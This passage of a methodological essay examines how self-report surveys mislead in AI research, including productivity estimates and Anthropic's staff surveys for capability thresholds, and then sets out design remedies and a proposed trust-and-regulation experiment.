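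METR recruited a convenience sample through software platforms, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Because the same people answered both questions, the survey is better evidence of the difference between the two sets of answers than of the average gain among technical workers.

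### Danish answers and Danish payrolls

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, made a much larger comparison by linking Danish workers' survey answers about chatbots to official data on their earnings and hours. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as marketing, IT support and teaching. Users reported saving an average of 3% of their time.

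The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares earnings changes in one group with those in a similar group over the same period. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and ruled out effects larger than 1%. A revised abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* instead rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. It gives the same result for intensive users and for workers who reported large gains.

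The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), keeps the 2% limit but puts more weight on how work is changing. Employers have reorganised tasks around AI, and some workers who adopted chatbots have moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, though still too few to raise average earnings.

Workers could have saved as much time as they reported without a detectable change in their pay or recorded hours. If employers passed a third of a 3% time saving on to workers, pay would rise by 1%, which a study that could rule out only increases above 2% would not exclude. A worker who saves 20% of the working week and receives a tenth of the benefit would gain only 2% in pay. Recorded hours can also stay the same if people fill the time they save with other work.

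The linked records avoid shared-method error, but they measure earnings, which are a different construct from productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard's study is strong evidence that chatbots had not raised or cut the pay of Danish office workers by the end of 2024, but weak evidence about whether the 3% was right. The records end in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

### What Anthropic's staff say and what they produce

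Anthropic has published both its employees' estimates and a measure of their output. In an early survey, staff reported a 50% productivity boost. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers added 8 times as much code per day as before coding agents. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain and thinks the fourfold estimate is probably somewhat too high as well.

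Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the code figures to estimate how much more researchers were achieving overall. The simplest version assumes that

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If other work goes no faster, an 8-fold rise in code multiplies research output by 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, which gives 2.8.

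The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily researchers can substitute code for other work. It depends far more on β, which Kwa holds fixed for simplicity. A share of 30% gives 1.9, and a share of 70% gives 4.3.

Counting lines of code also makes AI look more useful than it is. In the 2025 trial, the ten developers who had done tasks both with and without AI allowed wrote an estimated 1.8 times as much code per completed change when it was allowed, although the interval was wide (1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become longer to the same degree, the 8 falls to 4.4 and the estimate to about 2.1. Staff may also write code that adds little to their research, because it has become easy to write or because they enjoy it. Kwa gives about 2.5 as a best guess and says that others at METR disagree.

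The staff poll took place in the first quarter, when the code figure was 5.8 times the earlier level. With β at one half, that gives a 2.4-fold gain. To reach the fourfold gain that staff reported, the rest of their work would also have to be about 2.8 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic describes the gains as greater in engineering than in research judgement. The employees were probably too optimistic, but they were right that the gain was large.

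### Staff surveys as evidence about safety

Anthropic has also used employees' answers to judge whether a model is dangerous. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The company is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

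Anthropic used to rely on automated tests to show that a model fell short of a capability threshold, but by early 2026 its models were passing most of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The February 2026 risk report stated that none of them believed it met the threshold.

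METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous doubt.
- The title named the safety level at stake, and the opening line said that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
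- Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and not the 11 whose answers were reassuring, so the follow-up could correct errors in only one direction.

In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) added that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

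METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

Better wording would fix only part of the problem. Each employee supplies both the judgement of the model and the idea of what an entry-level researcher does, so the survey is single-source. Its sample is purposive, and METR asked Anthropic to say more about how long respondents had used the model. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, up to about one in six employees could have disagreed. Respondents also knew that their answers would help to classify their own company's product. A wish to see the model released, or a belief that their own jobs are hard to replace, would push them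 towards "unlikely", while pride in the model would push them the other way.

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview and this time did not follow up on their answers. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation. At most 28% of respondents gave a worrying answer, compared with 31% of the first answers about Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. Because the surveys were so small and offered different answer options, they can't show whether staff saw any change.

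Anthropic gave the surveys less weight this time. It based its conclusion mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, formed by talking to employees and watching their work, that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff in daily use. The system card (the safety report published with a model) also includes examples of the model's mistakes, outside testing, and an index of benchmark scores. The index showed faster progress, which Anthropic attributed to human research after interviewing the people involved.

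Anthropic also had to explain why a fourfold gain in productivity did not mean that progress had doubled. It answered that research also needs computing power to test ideas, and that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress equals the productivity gain raised to some power, this implies a power of about 0.19. Kwa cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that is nearer 0.55.

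| Productivity gain | Progress if the power is 0.19 | Progress if the power is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Kwa's estimate) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 times (staff survey) | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Under Anthropic's assumption, it makes no difference whether the staff exaggerated. Under Greenblatt's, the staff's answer puts the company just above the threshold of doubled progress, and Kwa's puts it below. Overestimating is at least the cautious error here, because it makes a model look closer to the threshold. The estimate of the power matters more than the survey, and Anthropic has not published how it made that estimate.

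By September 2026 Anthropic had more evidence to compare with its employees' opinions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date. The model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and a second model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. Anthropic still gave the most weight to its staff's daily experience of using the model. METR's outside assessment also drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an employee interview, though METR ran a few tests itself.

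## Study designs that reduce the problem

Because the researchers in METR's first trial collected recorded times as well as opinions, they could show how wrong developers were about their own speed. A separate source of data is the strongest protection against shared-method error. The weaker remedies below matter because many questions about AI concern attitudes, which only the respondent can report.

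### A second source or a second occasion

Correlations between two measures are typically 1.6 to 2.5 times as large when both come from the same person as when they come from different sources. Studies of AI could therefore take one measure from a usage log, exam marks or a firm's accounts. Podsakoff and colleagues describe a study that asked chief executives about their firms' finances but assessed social responsibility from the firms' websites. A study of responsible AI could do the reverse, asking managers about governance and taking revenue from published accounts.

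Companies may refuse to share personnel records, and matching records to answers takes time. When several people know the same organisation, researchers can instead randomly ask half of them about the cause and the other half about the effect, then compare the two averages across organisations. If five managers at each firm rated its AI controls and five others rated its results, one manager's favourable view could not influence both ratings. But the effective sample size is then the number of firms, so 1,000 managers would provide only 100 data points. A reputation that all ten managers believe in would also still affect both ratings.

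When the same person must answer all the questions, researchers can ask about the cause and the effect on different days. Correlations measured at the same time are on average 1.21 times those measured with a delay when both constructs are favourable, 1.22 times when the cause is unfavourable and the effect favourable, and 1.44 times when both are unfavourable. But the ratio is 0.94 when the cause is favourable and the effect unfavourable, as with trust in AI and worry about it. Delays of three weeks to a month clearly weaken correlations, but a one-hour delay does not. Podsakoff and colleagues have nevertheless reviewed manuscripts that used a one-hour delay.

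Ordinary changes of opinion could account for much of the reduction in correlation. Suppose that support for AI rules correlates at 0.30 with current trust, and that current trust correlates at 0.80 with the same person's trust a month ago. The delayed correlation would be 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.24, so the ratio of the same-time correlation to the delayed one would be 1.25 even without any shared-method error. Brawley Newlin (2023) warns in *On the Folly of Introducing A (Time-Based UMV), While Designing for B* that separating measurements in time can weaken true correlations, because each occasion adds its own error. Asking about the supposed cause on both occasions lets researchers estimate how much of the drop comes from real change and measurement error.

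A delay also does not remove people's lasting habits of answering. One solution is to ask all the questions several times and compare each person's answers with their own average, which removes any habit that stays constant. *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation*, a study of AI teaching assistants, used three waves and this kind of within-person analysis. A passing mood can still affect every answer a person gives on the same day.

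### Filler tasks and spacing

A cheaper option is to put an unrelated task in the middle of the questionnaire so that people forget their earlier answers. In an experiment that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, the task lasted 5, 7.5 or 10 minutes. The researchers checked whether each of 39 correlations fell as much as it did when the answers came from different people or were collected two weeks apart.

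| Length of filler task | Correlations that fell enough, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 |
| 7.5 minutes | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 12 |

The 7.5-minute task worked for all four correlations between attitudes, the kind most common in AI surveys, but for none of the six between personality traits. There is no obvious reason why 10 minutes should work less well than 7.5, so chance probably played a part. Rubenstein, Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues (2025) have since published the experiment with a replication in *On the efficacy of psychological separation to address common method variance*, and conclude that the task must last at least 7.5 minutes.

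Another experiment, *Manipulating common method variance via experimental conditions* (2022), found that neither a separation task nor a marker variable significantly changed the results, probably because there was little bias to remove. Separation tasks also take up respondents' time. The online experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) took the median respondent 6.5 minutes, and a filler task would more than double that.

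Researchers can reduce common method bias at no expense by spacing related questions apart. In *The proximity effect*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2009) found that, among 3,114 respondents, two questions about the same construct correlated at 0.62 when adjacent and at 0.35 with at least six positions between them. A scale of four such questions would have a reliability of about 0.87 with the first correlation and 0.68 with the second. Researchers who spread out their questions will therefore appear to have less reliable scales, although some of the lost reliability came only from people repeating their previous answer.

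Spacing related questions apart may not always weaken the correlation between their answers. *Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* reports two studies of personality questionnaires with randomly ordered questions, one with 742 respondents and one with 205, and neither showed any sign of this effect. Random order is still worth using because it takes little effort and stops any one arrangement of questions from shaping everyone's answers.

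### Reversed statements and markers

If a scale has equal numbers of statements for and against the same thing, habitual agreement raises one half of the score and lowers the other, so its effect mostly cancels out, even though people may still agree out of habit.

The side effects of reverse wording are confusion and carelessness. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, analysed answers from 700 patients to 20 statements about fatigue, half of them reversed ("I feel fit"). They found no evidence that reversal prevented biased answers and recommend wording all statements in the same direction. Their figures also don't show much harm from reversal. An average of 5.4% of patients gave answers at least three points apart on the five-point scale to pairs with similar content and opposite wording, compared with 5.0% for pairs worded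 in the same direction.

Reversed statements can also look like a separate construct in a factor analysis. Van Sonderen and colleagues cite a finding that this can happen when as few as 10% of respondents are careless. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommends using such statements sparingly and warns that adding "not" is especially confusing.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated chatbot answers on political issues. The only reversed statement, "This AI response is biased against my view", had the weakest correlations with the others, which is hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to the extra mental effort that reversed statements demand, but another possible explanation is that someone could think an answer is good and slightly biased. A safer choice is a reversed statement about the same thing as the original,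 such as the AIMS survey's paired statements for and against regulation that slows AI development.

Researchers who use a marker variable should name it before collecting data, because otherwise they can pick whichever question gives the smallest correction. *Does Your Data Suffer from Common Method Variance?* (Miller and Simmering, 2022) recommends a ready-made marker, people's attitude to the colour blue. Its questions can use the same agree-or-disagree format as the rest of the survey, and few theories about AI make predictions about people's attitude to blue.

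With 400 respondents, a marker correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.20, so researchers should report how the corrected result varies across that range.

### Questions that measure what they name

The remedies above can't help if a question measures the wrong thing. In cognitive interviews, a few people think aloud as they answer a draft questionnaire while researchers watch. The researchers check that people understand each question, can remember what it asks about, can fit their answer to the scale and are comfortable giving it. The CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing* notes that US federal statistical agencies use the method frequently.

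Google researchers tested their survey on AI coding tools by interviewing nine engineers in one round and eight in another. According to *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025), they found vague questions, questions that asked two things at once, and answer scales that made little sense to the engineers. Seventeen interviews can't show how common a misreading is, but a serious one will often come up in the first few. Most AI surveys skip this step. In 38 of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had no feedback from participants at the design stage.

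Wording can matter a lot even for a factual question. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and by late 2025 about 10% said they did. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", which includes uses the old wording left out, such as marketing and finance. The figure rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. Because the bureau changed the wording for every firm at once, the rise may include a little real growth. Giving random halves of the sample the old and new wording for one round would have isolated the effect of the wording. AI Impacts randomized wording in this way in its questions to researchers.

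The bureau also planned interviews to test new AI questions. Its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) begins with whether respondents can answer the questions as intended. Such interviews show why people misread a question, and a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns the wording, measures how much the misreading changes the result.

Defining terms for respondents also helps. The AIMS survey shows short definitions of words such as "sentience" at the top of every page that uses them (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). This makes the answers easier to interpret, but they describe the opinions of people who have just read a definition, which most of the public hasn't.

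International surveys also need a check for measurement invariance. Researchers ask several questions about each construct and test whether people with the same overall score answer each question similarly in every country. If Germans and Brazilians with equal trust in AI respond differently to "I would rely on AI at work", that question can't be used to compare the two countries. However, this test won't detect a national habit of agreeing that raises every answer equally, so the habit will look like higher trust. Balanced scales protect better against that problem.

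Researchers can check answers about behaviour against records for a random part of the sample. Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents share their chatbot logs, and logged use correlates at 0.30 with attitude, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.42. If self-reported use correlates at 0.47 with attitude, the interval is narrow enough to show that reporting errors have inflated that correlation. Researchers should also report how many people refused to share their logs and how their answers differed from those of people who agreed.

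Finally, researchers should publish the full questionnaire. Without the wording, readers could not have seen that half of Gerlich's critical thinking questions were about AI.

### Following up people who did not answer

Even when researchers recruit at random, many people won't answer. A paid follow-up can show how much that matters. Suppose a university invites 1,000 randomly chosen staff to take a survey on AI. Of the 400 who reply, 60% support a rule on its use. The researchers then offer $50 each to 150 randomly chosen nonrespondents. Ninety accept, and 45% of them support the rule.

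The first wave, which 40% of staff answered, would alone suggest 60% support. Of the 90 people who answered the follow-up, 45% supported the rule. If they are typical of everyone who didn't reply at first, overall support is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45%, or 51%. The follow-up narrows the possible range even without that assumption. Before it, support could have been anywhere from 24%, if every non-respondent opposed the rule, to 84%, if every one supported it. Afterwards, only the views of people like the 60 who refused the money are unknown. They make up 24% of the staff, so the range is 40% to 64% before sampling error. The payments cost $4,500, and increasing the original sample tenfold would not have narrowed the 24% to 84% range.

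### Evidence for a mediator

To claim that X affects Y through M, researchers should randomise X if they can. People would still choose their own level of M. Researchers can avoid this by also randomising M in a separate group, if possible.

Where neither is possible, researchers should measure all three variables in at least three waves. In the earlier invented example, X affected Y only through M, but in a survey from any one month, most of the effect appeared to bypass M. With three monthly waves, researchers could predict M in the second month from the first month's X and M, and Y in the third month from the second month's M and Y. The estimated effects of X on M and of M on Y would both be 0.3, their true value, and the estimated direct effect of X on Y would be zero. This works because the gap between waves matches the speed of the process. Researchers rarely know that speed in advance,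 which is a good reason to use more waves.

Measuring each variable once, in a different wave, is not enough, because the analysis can't control for people's starting levels. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* measured the predictor, mediator and outcome at different times across three waves. The researchers acknowledge that this separation reduced shared-method error but did not eliminate it.

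Any mediation study should also report how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the indirect effect. In the simple model, this is the correlation between M and Y after removing the part of each that X predicts, which any statistics package can calculate. For the three unrelated questions that all correlated at 0.24, this value is 0.19. It would show readers that a modest shared influence could explain the whole indirect effect, as it did in that example.

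### A better test of trust and support for AI rules

Bullock and colleagues concluded from a one-time questionnaire that trust in government increases support for AI regulation, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.23 for their two measures of trust. Political scientists have tested a similar claim about redistribution, and their study designs could be used to test this one.

*Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (Peyton, 2020) used texts about political corruption to produce large changes in Americans' trust in three experiments. The effect on support for redistribution was negligible, similar to the results of two placebo experiments. *Political trust and redistribution preferences* (Devine, 2024) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people in Britain. Some participants read a scientist's account of a good or bad experience working with the government, and others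 read about working in a bookshop. The scientist's accounts changed trust but not views on spending, even when the question mentioned higher taxes.

Devine also followed about 12,600 people in Switzerland over 19 years. People with more trust were slightly more supportive of social spending, but when a person's trust changed, their support hardly changed. A one-time questionnaire would have detected only the first pattern. The results could be different for AI regulation, partly because fewer people have settled views on it, so the claim needs to be tested separately there.

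Researchers recruit 7,500 US adults from a large opt-in panel, with quotas for age, education and party. In wave 1, respondents answer questions about AI rules, trust and several unrelated topics. About 6,000 return a month later for wave 2, which contains the experiment, and about 4,800 return a month after that for wave 3, which tests whether any effect lasts. Another 1,200 people from a randomly recruited panel take only the wave 2 questionnaire. That group is too small to detect a small effect on support, but it can show whether the experiment's texts change trust as much outside the opt-in panel.

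At the start of wave 2, software randomly assigns 2,400 people to a text that portrays the government favourably, 2,400 to one that portrays it unfavourably, and 1,200 to a text about something else. Each text is about 150 words long, and respondents can't continue for 30 seconds, as in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The texts summarise real audits, so nobody is deceived. They don't mention technology or regulation, because doing so could influence support directly.

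Half of each government group reads about honesty and half about competence. *Political Trust and Redistribution*, a 2024 experiment from Tokyo University of Science, similarly separated politicians' collusion with the rich from government waste. The distinction between honesty and competence matters because the AIMS result came mostly from questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

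Respondents first rate two statements for AI rules and two against, each mentioning a cost such as slower medical progress. They can then click a link to write to their member of Congress about AI rules, so the researchers record behaviour as well as opinion. Questions about trust in government, AI companies and AI itself come last, so that people can't adjust their earlier answers to be consistent with them. Researchers test all the wording in 20 think-aloud interviews beforehand. The questionnaire also includes the questions about the colour blue. If the favourable text makes people like blue more, it has probably improved their mood as well as their trust.

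**Analysis.** The main estimate, registered before wave 2, is

effect of trust = difference in support between the two government groups / difference in their trust

with both differences in standard deviations and adjusted for wave 1 answers. Researchers exclude people only for failing attention checks before the text. Excluding people for failing checks afterwards could make the groups different, because the texts may affect who pays attention.

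Suppose the two texts move trust 0.6 standard deviations apart. A pilot with 500 people would have to confirm this, since one of Devine's favourable texts, which added a mention of public spending, barely changed trust. If the effect of trust on support is 0.09, the texts would then produce a difference in support of 0.054 standard deviations. If answers in waves 1 and 2 correlate at 0.7, the study has about a 75% chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 46% without the wave 1 answers.

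If the texts change trust as planned and the 95% interval for the effect lies entirely below 0.09, the result refutes the claim for any effect as large as the smaller published coefficient. If the true effect is zero, the study has about a 75% chance of producing that result. An interval entirely above zero would support the claim. If only the competence text raises support, the evidence favours a narrower claim, that people want AI rules when they think the government can enforce them. If the texts fail to change trust, the study has not tested the claim. Even a clear null result would apply only to trust changed by a short text, and trust built up over many years might still matter.

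| Item | Number and assumed price | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud interviews | 20 at $100 | $2,000 |
| Pilot of the texts | 500 at $4 | $2,000 |
| Wave 1 | 7,500 at $4 | $30,000 |
| Wave 2 | 6,000 at $4 | $24,000 |
| Wave 3 | 4,800 at $4 | $19,200 |
| Random-panel comparison | 1,200 at $25 | $30,000 |
| Total, without staff time | | $107,200 |

The prices are planning assumptions for short questionnaires, and real quotes vary widely. At $25 an interview, using the random panel for all three waves would cost about $460,000, which isn't worth it here because the main comparison is between randomly assigned groups. A team with about $60,000 could drop wave 3 and the random panel and still run the main test.

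### One questionnaire and no budget

A student or small team with a free survey tool and a few hundred volunteers can still avoid the worst errors:

- Ask five to ten people outside the project to think aloud as they answer a draft, and rewrite whatever confuses them.
- Randomise something. Most survey software can show different texts to random groups, which turns a questionnaire into an experiment. With 300 people in two groups, it would reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more.
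- If there is nothing to randomise, reverse the order of the question blocks for a random half. A correlation that changes with the order is a warning sign, although with 300 people only differences of about 0.2 or more will stand out.
- Ask for an email address and send the outcome questions a month later. This costs nothing but patience and some lost respondents.
- Include one fact that respondents can look up, such as the number of chats in their chatbot history last week, alongside the opinions.
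- Include a pair of opposite statements to estimate acquiescence, and a marker variable named in advance.
- Report how many people received the invitation, and publish the questionnaire and the full table of correlations.
- Recalculate the main result with shared correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 removed from every pair, and report it even if it disappears.

The team should also leave out mediation analysis and report whether people who trust the government support AI rules more or less than people who don't, without claiming that trust is the reason.
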